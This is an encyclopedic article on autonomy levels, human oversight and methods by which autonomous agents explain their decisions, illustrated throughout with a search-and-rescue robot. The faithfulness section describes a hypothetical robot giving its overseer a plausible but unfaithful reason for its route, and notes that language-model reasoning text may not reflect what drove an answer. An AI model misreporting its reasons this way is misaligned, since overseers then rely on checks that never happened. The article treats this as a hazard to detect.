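# Explaining autonomous decisions to human overseers, and the trade-off with autonomy

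## Autonomy, oversight and explanation

An autonomous system makes some decisions and carries them out without waiting for a person's approval. Its autonomy is the range of decisions it handles this way. A thermostat has very little autonomy, a warehouse robot that plans its own path has more, and a software agent that turns a one-line request into an hour of browsing, coding and sending messages has more still. Usually a person, the overseer, remains answerable for what the system does and can monitor it, approve or correct its decisions, or stop it. To do this well, the overseer has to know what the system decided and why, early enough to use that information. In this setting, an explanation is information about why a system did something, will do it, or did not do it.

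Whether autonomy and explanation trade off depends a good deal on what the two words mean. Many people think they do, and that the more a system does alone, the less anyone will understand it.

Limited autonomy is autonomy with set bounds beyond which the system must ask, hand over or stop. For example, a search robot in an earthquake-damaged building might map the rooms, look for survivors and choose its own route while an incident commander follows its progress from outside, but it must ask the commander before rescuers go in. The scale in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) instead uses "limited autonomy" for an agent that decides for itself when to transfer control back to a human. This is a weaker guarantee, because the commander would depend on the robot to recognise when it cannot handle a situation.

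### Degrees and kinds of autonomy

Engineers first studied the matter under the name of automation, which the FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the American aviation regulator's design standard, defines as a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a human used to carry out. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and their manipulators, and graded the possible divisions of labour between operator and computer in ten levels. The version in common use comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. In paraphrase:

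1. The computer gives no help; the person decides and does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out the suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always tells the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and tells the person only if the person asks.
9. It acts, and tells the person only if it decides to.
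10. It decides and acts alone and ignores the person.

From level 7 to level 9, the computer always acts on its own, and the levels differ only in how much it tells the person. The scale therefore makes telling people less part of the definition of being more autonomous, so the trade-off it shows between autonomy and explanation only reflects how its makers ordered the levels. An engineer could build a robot that acts entirely alone and reports every step.

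A single number also doesn't show which part of the work the machine has taken over. Parasuraman and colleagues split the work into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting), and a system can be highly autonomous at one stage and much less so at another. The search robot scans the rooms, builds its map and estimates which floors will bear a person's weight, all without human help, but it only recommends whether to send rescuers in. The commander makes that decision based on the robot's analysis, and if she cannot find out why the robot rated a floor as sound, the decision is hers mostly in name. So explanation can matter a great deal even at a stage where a person still decides.

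The most useful autonomy scale for AI agents ranks them by the role they leave to the user. An AI agent here is a software system built around one or more AI models that acts on an environment such as a computer desktop. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers meant it to work without user involvement. They illustrate their five levels with the same agent, tools and request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States), and change only what the user can do.

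| User's role | What the user does | What the user can see and change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Plans and directs the work; the agent helps on call | Suggestions, which the agent carries out only after approval |
| 2. Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | Full view of progress; can edit the plan and take over at any time |
| 3. Consultant | Gives preferences and direction when the agent asks | A plan to comment on; can pause the agent and request changes |
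| 4. Approver | Clears obstacles and signs off consequential actions | A plan on display only; can accept or reject specific actions |
| 5. Observer | Watches | Activity logs and an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability, because the model and tools stay the same at every level of autonomy. A very capable agent can ask before each step, and a weak one can run unattended on a simple job. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. A program that runs all day in the background without supervision but can only call a calculator has high autonomy and low agency.

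The right-hand column of the table is relevant to the trade-off. An approver still sees the plan but, unlike a consultant, can't change it before the agent starts. Overseers lose information and influence at different rates as autonomy rises, and a designer can adjust either one without the other.

The role names are easy to confuse because similar ones can describe very different amounts of autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, also covers a scale that names the AI's role. On that scale, "AI as a consultant" means a system that acts only when a human invokes it, whereas Feng's "user as a consultant" means an agent that takes the initiative over long stretches of work.

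### In, on and off the loop

People who write about oversight often use "in the loop" and "on the loop" interchangeably. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose to separate them by asking what would happen if the person did nothing. The person is in the loop if no decision would be made, and on the loop if the decision would be made anyway but the person could have prevented or changed it. On the ten-level scale, the dividing line falls between level 5, where the computer waits for approval, and level 6, where it gives the person a chance to veto before it acts. This one step changes what happens when a commander is distracted, because the robot waits at level 5 but proceeds at level 6.

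Baum and Laux further divide being on the loop by timing:

- In synchronous oversight a person watches in real time and can step in before the decision takes effect.
- In asynchronous oversight the person reviews what happened and corrects future behaviour. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) offers an everyday case, in which tutors read the records of students' chats with an AI system and give structured feedback on its answers.
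- In anticipatory oversight the person sets the limits beforehand and can revise them in the light of how the system behaves.

"Off the loop" (or "out of the loop") usually describes decisions that no person takes part in or could correct in time. One system can combine all of these arrangements. In Baum and Laux's example, a car asks before it changes lanes, picks its own route subject to override, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could intervene, though a human may have set the braking thresholds. Similarly, the search robot's commander is in the loop for sending rescuers in and on the loop for the robot's route. When masonry falls and the robot reverses within a fraction of a second, she is off the loop, except insofar as she chose the safety margins that morning. Whether a human is in the loop therefore depends on which decision is meant.

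Baum and Laux place oversight in the legal sense on the loop, and treat a person whose approval the process requires as part of the process rather than its overseer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) counts validating a system's behaviour as oversight too, and points out that commercial agents now ask their own users for approval as they work, which blurs the line between user and overseer. This looser, more ordinary usage is more practical here, since a person whose approval is required needs reasons at least as much as one who has a veto.

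The commander's position in the loop also determines when an explanation can be useful. If the robot must stop and wait for approval, the commander can receive the explanation during the pause. If the robot keeps moving unless the commander intervenes, the explanation must be short and available whenever the commander starts to doubt the robot. For decisions made off the loop, the explanation can come only before or after the mission.

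### What an overseer has to be able to do

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and derive four conditions from it. The overseer needs causal power, meaning that something they do makes a real difference; epistemic access, meaning that they know enough about the situation to pick the right action; self-control, including the ability to keep paying attention; and fitting intentions, meaning that they want to reduce the risk. For example, an overseer who has a working stop button but cannot tell when to press it has causal power but lacks epistemic access.

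Explanation serves mainly the second condition. According to Sterz and colleagues, it must cover what the system is doing and what state it is in, the risks and benefits, how the overseer can influence the system, what each intervention would lead to, and which of those results is best. They do not require perfect knowledge, only enough for the overseer to do the job, so an explanation should be judged by whether it provides the knowledge needed for that job.

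The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14*, the human-oversight provision in the EU's AI Act, requires that the overseers of a high-risk system be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it for anomalies, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, interpret that output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely.

These abilities call for different explanations. To know the robot's limits, the commander needs a general account before it goes in, for example that its heat camera misses people under wet rubble and that it estimates the strength of timber floors poorly. Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, call an explanation global if it covers all of a system's outcomes and local if it covers one particular outcome, so this account is global. To monitor the robot, the commander needs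 brief, continuous updates that maintain situation awareness (perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next). An update such as "heading to the east stairwell, expect to lose radio for two minutes" is more useful for this than a page of reasons.

To intervene, the commander needs warning before the action takes effect and some idea of what will happen if she overrides it. For example, she needs to know whether the robot will lose the survivor it was tracking if she orders it back from the stairwell. When the robot asks to send rescuers in, she needs a detailed explanation of that particular recommendation, including the evidence for it, the alternatives, and how certain the estimates are. An explanation that suits one of these moments can be useless at another. The full case for entering the east wing would hinder her if it scrolled past while she was trying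 to judge whether the robot was about to fall down a shaft.

### Explanation, transparency and faithfulness

Rosenfeld and Richardson report that researchers often use "explainability", "interpretability" and "transparency" as synonyms, but elsewhere give them different meanings without saying so. Their own definitions distinguish the decision rule the system actually uses (*L*), a representation of that rule shown to a person (*I*), and the understanding the person ends up with. They wrote with machine-learning classifiers in mind, but the distinction applies equally well to a robot's planner.

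On this account, a system is interpretable if there is a representation of its logic, *I*, that a human can make sense of. It is explainable to the extent that the user comes to understand that logic. Transparency depends on two properties of *I*, explicitness and faithfulness. Explicitness is how readily the intended reader can understand *I*, so the same diagram can be explicit for an engineer and opaque for a fire officer. Faithfulness is how closely the logic of *I* resembles that of the system's rule, *L*. A system is transparent when *I* is both explicit and faithful, which in effect means that the representation and the rule are the same (*I* ≃ *L*). A small decision tree is transparent because a person can follow it from branch to branch. A deep neural network is not transparent, and people can interpret it only through a second tool, which may not describe it accurately.

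Agent designers often use "transparency" more loosely, to mean that something is visible on a screen. When Feng's approver-level agent displays its plan "for transparency", the user sees the plan but not how the agent arrived at it.

A bare log falls short in a different way, because most of what it records is useless to the commander, even if all of it is true. The robot might record ten position estimates a second, every candidate route and the score of each. The earliest self-explaining programs similarly printed their chain of reasoning, and their designers assumed that the reader could follow it. Rosenfeld and Richardson, who report that such traces have been called "naïve explanations", consider them better suited to debugging. They also summarise the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's account, in which an explanation answers a question about why one possibility was chosen over others.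 A bare log isn't tied to any such question. If the commander asks "Why the north stairwell and not the south?", perhaps two lines of the log are relevant.

Most of the danger comes from explanations that are plausible but not faithful. Rosenfeld and Richardson reserve "justification" for an argument that a decision is correct, whether or not it reflects how the system reached that decision. Suppose the robot took the north stairwell because its planner penalises routes with weak radio reception and the signal was stronger there. Asked why, it reports that the south stairwell looked unstable. That may even be true, but the commander will infer that the robot compared the two for stability and that the north one passed. If she sends a team up it, she is relying on an inspection that never took place. If the robot had answered faithfully ("better radio signal"), it would have sounded less impressive,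 but she would have known that somebody still had to check the stairs.

She also cannot detect the problem by asking whether the explanation makes sense, because it does. An explanation is faithful only if it matches the mechanism that produced the decision, so someone has to check it against that mechanism, for instance by changing the radio signal in a simulation and seeing whether the robot changes its route.

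### An agent that can explain itself

In *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, a two-page challenge to the field, Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017) used the term "explainable agency" for the general ability of an autonomous agent to explain its decisions and the reasoning behind them. They had in mind agents that pursue goals over time by making a plan, carrying it out and revising it when things go wrong. They required such an agent to have four abilities.

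- It must explain the decisions it made while planning: which alternatives it considered, what it expected from each, and why it preferred the one it chose.
- It must report what it actually did, at whatever level of detail suits the listener, and connect those actions to its goals and inferences.
- It must explain how events departed from the plan and how it adapted. On request it should also say what would have been better in hindsight, or what it would have done had things gone differently.
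- It must put all this in terms of beliefs, goals and activities that people recognise, even if it computes with something quite different inside.

The search robot shows why the list treats planning and adaptation separately. Suppose it planned to sweep the building floor by floor, but abandoned the second floor and went to the basement after a corridor collapsed. A perfect account of the original plan would not explain to the commander why the robot is in the basement, nor would a perfect record of its movements, which would only show her where it is.

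Langley and colleagues also concluded that an agent must represent its choices and criteria in a form that supports explanation. It needs an episodic memory that stores the states, actions and values it considered, the reasons for its selections, and the surprises that made it replan. It also needs a way to interpret a question, find the relevant part of that memory and report it comprehensibly. Recording reasons as the agent decides can make its explanations more faithful, because later answers can draw on that record, whereas an agent that stored only its actions can only reconstruct its reasons. Langley and colleagues knew of no system that met all four requirements, though they thought much of the technology already existed. They also said that the turn to statistical learning had made explanation harder to support.

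Langley and colleagues concentrated on agents that receive instructions, work with little or no interaction and then explain their decisions in a debriefing, which they judged much harder than explaining single choices as they arise. A debriefing supports asynchronous oversight and can improve the next mission, but it comes too late for the commander who has to decide within a minute whether to call the robot back. She needs the agent to use the same four abilities during the run and give shorter explanations. To judge whether an agent has succeeded, Langley and colleagues suggested subjective ratings of clarity and trust, as well as the more objective measure of whether people can predict what the agent will do in future situations.

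### Three claims inside one trade-off

"More autonomy, less explanation" can mean that systems produce less explanation, that people can absorb less of it, or that people need less of it for oversight. Any one of these claims can be true while the others are false, but writers regularly cite evidence for one as support for another. The remedies also differ. Builders can make a system give more reasons if it gives too few, but more reasons may make things worse for an overseer who already misses half of what the system sends.

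The claim that more autonomous systems produce less explanation is plausible because a robot that must ask permission has to justify its request, and it loses that occasion to explain itself when it no longer has to ask. But autonomy does not necessarily reduce the output. Even the most autonomous agent on Feng's scale keeps activity logs, and an agent with the episodic memory that Langley and colleagues described would have more to record the longer it worked alone. Researchers can test the claim without human subjects by examining what a system outputs and how faithful that output is.

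An old worry about supervising machines is that people absorb less. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing number of jobs in which operators have "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". A commander who steers a robot by hand knows why it turned left, because she turned it. A commander who looks up every few minutes has to work out the reason, and one with a dozen robots may have time for only a line of explanation from each. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) considered the idea that intermediate levels of automation might keep operators involved and so more aware of the situation. Tests in this area have to involve people and measure what they know, what they can predict and which errors they catch.

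There are two arguments that people need less explanation as systems become more autonomous. A more reliable system makes fewer mistakes, so an overseer has less to find, and a person who no longer makes a decision may have no use for the reasons behind it. Most writers on oversight lean the other way. Langley and colleagues held that understanding agents becomes more essential as their abilities grow, and the European Commission's text makes oversight measures proportionate to a system's autonomy as well as its risks. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts Feng's levels to sort agents by risk and calls for stricter controls at the higher levels. These are all claims about what ought to happen. To find out whether a commander with a reliable robot would make worse decisions without its reasons, researchers have to withhold the reasons and count the errors.

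## Explaining plans and learned policies

How much an autonomous system can explain depends partly on how it makes decisions. Some agents work from explicit goals and plans, and a program can look up the reasons for a decision in the same data the agent used to make it. Others have learned by trial and error which action to take in which situation. They may contain nothing that a person would recognise as a reason, so anyone who wants one has to construct it from the agent's internal numbers or its behaviour.

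### Tracing an action back to goals and beliefs

Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents are the standard example of the explicit kind. An agent's beliefs are what it takes to be true, its desires are outcomes it might pursue, and its intentions are the desires it has committed to. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) describes a cycle in which new observations update the agent's beliefs, the agent generates desires based on those beliefs, and a filter keeps the desires it can realistically achieve. The agent then selects a plan for each intention. Unlike desires, intentions may not contradict each other. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (2025) provides a formal vocabulary for the links between these states (a belief motivates a desire, an intention fulfils one), so that software can follow the links to reconstruct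 the agent's deliberation.

People explain each other's actions in much the same terms that a BDI agent uses to store its reasons, so those reasons need little translation. Tim Miller's survey of the social sciences, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), reports that people favour desires over beliefs in their explanations and leave out beliefs that are already clear to the listener.

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, describes how a program can extract them. The agent's options form a goal-plan tree, with a goal at the top, ways of achieving it below, and actions at the bottom. At some branches the agent must do everything underneath, while at others it picks one option, and each option may have a condition. In Winikoff's example, an agent that wants coffee can get it from the kitchen, which is free but requires a staff card, from the office of a colleague,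 Ann, if she is in, or from a shop, if the agent has money. On one run, the agent picks up its own staff card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee.

Asked why it got its own card, the program starts from that action and climbs the tree. It collects the goals above the action, the conditions that made the action possible, the conditions that ruled out other options, and the agent's preferences among options that were still open. The result has six parts:

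- The agent wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann was not in her office.
- It preferred its own card to a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

Someone who only wondered why the agent didn't borrow a card doesn't need most of this. A contrastive question ("why this instead of that?") lets the program leave out whatever the two options have in common. Both cards lead to kitchen coffee, so the program omits Ann's absence and the shop and gives only two reasons, that the agent had its own card and that it preferred to use it. If the person names no alternative, the program works out an answer for every alternative open at that point and combines the answers.

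Winikoff tested how much shorter contrastive explanations are than full ones on 1,000 randomly generated trees. Once full explanations passed about ten parts, the typical contrastive explanation stayed roughly the same size however long the full one became. An agent with more options therefore does not have to give its overseer longer answers if the overseer asks a specific question.

However, shorter explanations were not clearly better than none. Winikoff described a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone to online participants, with three situations for each. Participants received full explanations, shorter contrastive ones or none. Winikoff kept 104 of 161 responses after checking them for attention and consistency. Contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones (for the drone, a median of 3.67 against 3.17 on a five-point scale), but neither kind produced significantly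 more trust than no explanation. In two of the six situations, people who read the full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who received no explanation.

Since both systems were behaving well, the loss of confidence was a drawback. But the study did not measure whether an explanation would have helped anyone notice a bad decision, which matters more for oversight. It did show that a contrastive explanation can answer a different question from the one the user has in mind. When the robot turned a pancake with a spatula, the explanation compared this with tossing the pancake, and the filter removed the fact that the pancake was ready to turn. A user who wondered why the robot acted at that moment would not have found out. Winikoff suspects that this is why participants preferred the full explanation in this case, and recommends letting the user choose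 the alternative to compare against.

BDI explanations are largely faithful because the tree is part of the program that made the decision, whereas a language model's reasoning text may not match what drove its answer. They are less reliable about preferences. If the kitchen and the shop were both open and the agent chose the kitchen, the basic version of Winikoff's method infers that the agent preferred the kitchen, and it would report the same preference if the agent had picked at random. More detailed trees can record what each option is worth, but even these don't explain where the agent's beliefs came from or why an engineer gave it those options.

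### Forcing the alternative

An automated planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to a goal. It may not record the options it passed over, so there may be no search tree to examine afterwards. But a program can rerun the planner, require the plan to include the overseer's alternative, and compare the results.

For *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) first checked what people want to know about plans. They showed 15 participants plans from three settings and collected 168 questions, of which 157 began with "why". About 90% were contrastive questions about a particular decision. Participants most often asked why an action was in the plan at all.

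Their running example is a warehouse where two robots, Tom and Jerry, must put two pallets on the right shelves. In the original plan, which takes 20.003 minutes, Tom prepares the shelves and Jerry carries both pallets. Since Tom passes the second pallet early on, a user might ask why Tom doesn't pick it up. The program then takes these steps:

1. It adds a new fact to the planner's model of the task, "Tom has loaded pallet 2", which only that action can make true.
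2. It adds this fact to the goal, so that any valid plan must include the action.
3. It gives the altered problem to the same planner, which returns a plan lasting 23.502 minutes.
4. It checks the new plan against the original model and displays the two plans side by side, with the differences highlighted.

Having Tom load the pallet makes the job about three and a half minutes longer. Similar changes to the model can forbid an action, replace it, reorder it or confine it to a time window. Comparing the new plan with the original sometimes reveals a reason that is hard to see in the original alone. For example, a user might think Tom prepares a shelf too early and ask for him to do it eight minutes later. In the resulting plan, Tom is still standing in front of the shelf when Jerry needs to reach it, and the job takes seven and a half minutes longer.

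The search robot's commander could ask in the same way why the robot isn't taking the south stairwell. The planner would find the best route it could through that stairwell, and she would see how much time it would add or how much radio contact the robot would lose. She could then add another condition and ask again. Krarup and colleagues added up to twelve constraints, one after another, to each of 30 test problems. With all twelve in place, the planner still found a plan within five minutes for 20 of the problems.

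This can go wrong in several ways. The planner can comply with a suggestion without using it. When the user asks why Tom doesn't prepare shelf 4, the new plan has Tom prepare the shelf and then carry on as before, so the user learns little about whether shelf 4 could have been useful. The planner can also fail to find a plan. In a test with randomly generated questions, it found none within the time limit for 86 of 840 altered problems. The overseer then can't tell whether her alternative is impossible or just hard to plan for.

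The same test showed that the overseer's alternative can be better than the original. In one problem about moving and stacking crates, forcing the planner to replace a single action shortened the plan by about a third. Planners often stop at a good plan because finding the best one would take too long, so asking "why not?" also checks the plan.

The comparison is faithful to the planner's model, since the same planner produces both plans, but it does not record how the planner arrived at the first one. The planner may never have considered sending Tom for the pallet, and may have calculated the three and a half minutes only because somebody asked. In that case, the answer would be what Rosenfeld and Richardson call a justification, although one that the overseer can check. Rerunning the planner also will not reveal that its model is wrong about the world. If the commander knows that a door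 is blocked and the robot does not, somebody has to correct the robot's model. Model reconciliation aims to find such differences.

Extra minutes are also a good reason only if the overseer cares mainly about time. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) bases explanations on broken rules instead. In its example, a program assigns nurses to shifts under twenty rules and looks for the schedule with the lowest penalty. Putting one nurse on a night shift that needs three adds seven penalty points (five for understaffing and one for each missing nurse), while ignoring a nurse's preference adds three. To explain an assignment, the system works out which penalties a different choice would have led to. Moving a nurse called Zelda off the day shift, for example, would break the rule that records her preference for days. Another nurse, Howard, has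 no recorded preferences and works a mixture of shifts, so the explanation for some of his shifts may be that another would have done just as well.

### Getting the information to the explainer

All these methods assume that the explaining program has the information the decision depended on. In a robot with many components, that takes deliberate design. Suppose the search robot has a collision sensor wired straight to its wheels. When the sensor stops the robot, the planning component detects only that the robot has stopped. If the commander asks why, the planner can report only a guess.

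Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, propose an architecture to prevent this. Their robot has a "Central Executive" containing a BDI agent, which makes the high-level decisions, and an Explainer, which answers questions about them. All the robot's information must reach the Central Executive. Components may exchange information directly to avoid bottlenecks, but only if the Central Executive receives the same information at the same time. The Explainer stores the raw sensor data, the belief the agent formed from it, and the plan this belief triggered.

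They illustrate the design with a rover that patrols a nuclear waste store and measures radiation near steel drums. On its way from waypoint A to waypoint B, the rover detects an obstacle and goes to waypoint C instead. When the operator asks why, the Explainer can link the sensor reading to the belief that there is an obstacle, and that belief to the rule against collisions. If the reading, the belief or the rule had bypassed the Explainer, the explanation would have a gap.

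The rover can also explain why it would refuse an instruction. An inspector might ask why it can't go to a waypoint too close to a drum. The Explainer has the agent evaluate the instruction without carrying it out, finds the condition that blocks it, and reports that the distance limit forbids the move. An inspector could use this to test safety rules before the rover enters the store. Luckcuck and colleagues had not yet built the system, so its value in use is unproven.

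Their design limits machine learning to narrower jobs, such as recognising objects in camera images, and its explanations don't cover how those jobs are done. "There is an obstacle ahead" accurately gives the robot's reason for changing route, even if the vision system has mistaken a shadow for a crate. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest also showing the operator the image so that she can judge for herself. That helps her check a single image, but it doesn't help when all of the robot's behaviour is learned.

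### Which inputs mattered

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and learns a policy, a rule that maps each state to an action. Many such agents also learn a value *Q*(*s*, *a*), which estimates the total future reward from taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy afterwards. If the policy is a neural network, the agent's reasons for choosing the north stairwell are spread across thousands or millions of weights. A robot with a learned policy and a BDI robot could be equally autonomous but differ greatly in how easy their decisions are to explain, so some of the difficulty that seems to come from autonomy actually comes from learning.

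A common way to explain a model's output is feature attribution, which divides the output among the model's inputs. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the best-known method, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). SHAP uses a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings fairly among its players, with the inputs as the players and the output as the winnings.

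Suppose the search robot scores the north stairwell at 90, using a radio-signal reading and a heat reading that may indicate survivors. With neither reading known, the average score is 40. With only the radio reading it is 60, and with only the heat reading it is 50. The radio reading therefore adds 20 points if it comes first (from 40 to 60) and 40 if it comes second (from 50 to 90). SHAP averages the two and credits the radio reading with 30 points. The heat reading adds 10 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so it gets 20. The average score plus the two credits equals the stairwell's score (40 + 30 + 20 = 90).

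For *n* inputs, the share of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum runs over every set *S* of the other inputs and *v*(*S*) is the expected output when only the inputs in *S* are known. The factorials count the orders in which those inputs could come first.

Exact shares always add up to the model's output, so the method is faithful in that narrow sense. But 30 inputs have more than a billion subsets, so practical tools usually have to take shortcuts or sample. They also need a way to represent an unknown input, and usually substitute values from other situations. This can create combinations that never occur, and choosing a different baseline changes the shares.

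A more basic limitation is that SHAP shows which inputs moved a score, when an overseer often wants to know what the agent was trying to achieve. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) compares this with asking someone why they put a pot on the hob. It may be relevant that the pot was full and the hob was free, but the person did it to cook pasta. The commander likewise learns from the SHAP values that the radio signal counted for 30 points, but not what the robot expected a good signal to do for the mission.

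### Splitting the reward by purpose

Reward decomposition directly addresses the purpose of an agent's actions. The designer divides the reward into named parts, and the agent learns a separate *Q*-value for each. It then chooses actions by the sum of these values. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) uses the parts to explain why an agent preferred one action to another.

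Suppose the search robot estimates these values for the two stairwells:

| Purpose | North | South | North's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding survivors | 40 | 46 | −6 |
| Avoiding damage | −12 | −10 | −2 |
| Keeping radio contact | −3 | −18 | +15 |
| Saving battery | −5 | −9 | +4 |
| Total | 20 | 9 | +11 |

The robot goes north because 20 is more than 9. To keep the explanation short, Juozapaitis and colleagues look for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages together. Here the disadvantages total 8 and radio contact alone is worth 15, so the explanation is "to keep radio contact". The table also shows the commander that the robot expects slightly more damage and fewer survivors on the north side. If the robot claimed to have gone north because the south stairwell looked unsafe, these numbers would contradict that claim.

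The explanation is faithful to the robot's calculation if the robot chooses by the sum and each part is estimated on the assumption that the robot will follow its overall policy afterwards. The estimates may still be wrong, and the table doesn't show which sensor readings led to them, though SHAP could be applied to each part to find out. The designer also has to choose the parts before training. If nobody separated the risk to survivors from the risk to the robot, the commander can't find out afterwards how the robot weighed one against the other.

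### Causes and counterfactuals

Reward decomposition shows which kinds of reward an action is expected to bring, but not how the action leads to them. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) explains these steps with a causal model. It applies the model to an agent playing a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, with four actions and nine state variables. A person first draws a graph of which variables affect which others, and through which actions. For example, supply depots allow a larger army, which destroys more enemy units and buildings, and this earns reward. During training, the system estimates the strength of each effect from the agent's experience.

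To answer "why did you build a supply depot?", the program follows the graph from the action to the reward. It reports only the first and last links of the chain, because the full chain could be too long to take in. To answer "why not barracks?", it uses the model to work out when barracks would be the better choice, then compares those conditions with the actual ones. In the paper's example, the agent has one supply depot, and barracks would make sense if it had three. The program's explanation is that a depot is the better choice because the agent needs more depots to destroy enemy units and buildings.

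Madumal and colleagues tested these explanations on 120 people in four equal groups. Participants watched five clips of the agent playing, and those in the groups with explanations could ask why it did or did not take an action. All participants then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next move. They scored two points for a correct answer, one for "I don't know" and none for a wrong answer.

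| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Causal, with finer-grained actions | 10.20 |
| Variables that an action is likely to increase | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

Participants given causal explanations predicted the agent's behaviour better than those given a list of relevant variables (p = 0.034) or no explanation (p = 0.006). The more detailed causal version did not differ significantly from either. Answering "I don't know" every time would have earned 8 points, so people without explanations had learned very little that helped them predict the agent, and even the best group's predictions were far from perfect. Participants did slightly worse when the agent's behaviour was new to them. Causal explanations did not significantly increase trust. The improvement in prediction is the more valuable result for oversight, because an overseer who can predict the agent's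 next action has a chance to stop it.

The explanations are approximations. Madumal and colleagues checked their causal models by using them to predict the agent's actions. With linear equations, the predictions were right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II, but only 68.4% for a simulated lunar lander and 56.9% for a two-legged walker, whose continuous movements the method can't handle properly. Even accurate predictions don't guarantee that an explanation is faithful to the policy. The causal model describes how actions affect the game, so an explanation built on it shows why building a depot would be sensible. If the policy had built the depot because of a quirk in its training, the program would produce the same explanation. The explanation also can't include any cause that the person who drew the graph left out.

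### Inferring purposes from behaviour

Sometimes an overseer can see only what an agent does, not its values or training. *Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) describes how to infer an agent's purposes from a record of its behaviour, using self-driving cars as the example. The method sorts the situations in the record into a limited number of states, then records how often the car takes each action in each state and what happens next. An analyst then lists the purposes the car might have, such as stopping at a stop sign or letting a pedestrian cross. Each purpose consists of a desirable action in a certain kind of state.

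The car's "intention" towards a purpose is the probability that it will reach a state and take an action that fulfil that purpose, summed over all the paths that lead there. If a car brakes hard when another vehicle cuts in, and the probability of avoiding a collision is high from that point, the explanation is that it braked to avoid a collision. The same calculation can identify times when a car ignored a stop sign.

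This kind of explanation is an approximation from the outside. It can only find purposes that the analyst listed, and it assumes the car's past behaviour is a good guide to its present behaviour. The intention score also does not separate what the car is aiming at from how easy it is to achieve. A score of 0.3 could mean the car is doing everything it can in a difficult situation, or that it could reach 0.9 but is mostly pursuing something else. Montese's ongoing work separates the two by also computing the highest score the car could attain if it chose every action with that purpose in mind. The aim is to explain how an agent ranks several purposes at once, for instance when it gives up a lane change to stay safe.

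### Showing the situations that matter

To get a general picture of a robot before deploying it, an overseer could watch hours of recordings, but most of them would show the robot rolling along empty corridors. Amir and Amir (2018), in *Highlights*, proposed an algorithm called HIGHLIGHTS that picks out a short selection of scenes in which the agent's choice makes the most difference. It measures the importance of a state as the gap between the agent's best and worst options there:

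*I*(*s*) = maxₐ *Q*(*s*, *a*) − minₐ *Q*(*s*, *a*)

In an empty corridor, the search robot's best action might be worth 20 and its worst 18, which gives an importance of 2. At the edge of an open lift shaft, backing away might be worth 20 and driving forward −80, which gives an importance of 100. The algorithm runs the agent, keeps the states with the highest importance, and shows each with a few moments before and after. The top scenes can easily all show the same lift shaft, so a second version of the algorithm also favours scenes that differ from each other.

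The summary shows what the agent does when a lot is at stake, but not why. The commander may see the robot back away from the shaft every time without learning whether it detected the drop or the yellow tape around it. The clips are accurate, but their selection depends on the agent's own estimates of what matters. If the robot has never learned that a sagging floor is dangerous, it will value all its options there about equally, and the summary will leave out the scenes the commander most needs to see.

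## Explanation as an exchange between agent and overseer

The explanation an overseer needs depends on what she already believes. Suppose a search robot takes the longer of two corridors because rubble blocks the shorter one. A commander who knows about the rubble needs no explanation, but one with last year's floor plan will think the robot has made a mistake. Telling her the merits of the longer corridor won't help, because she doesn't know that the shorter one is blocked. The robot must therefore estimate what she believes, and its best evidence is her questions, answers, corrections and approvals.

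### Correcting the overseer's model

Model reconciliation explains a plan by correcting the differences between the agent's model of the task and the person's. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) objected that earlier planners explained decisions using only their own model, which is a "soliloquy" unless the listener shares that model. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) still defines explanation essentially as the 2017 paper proposed.

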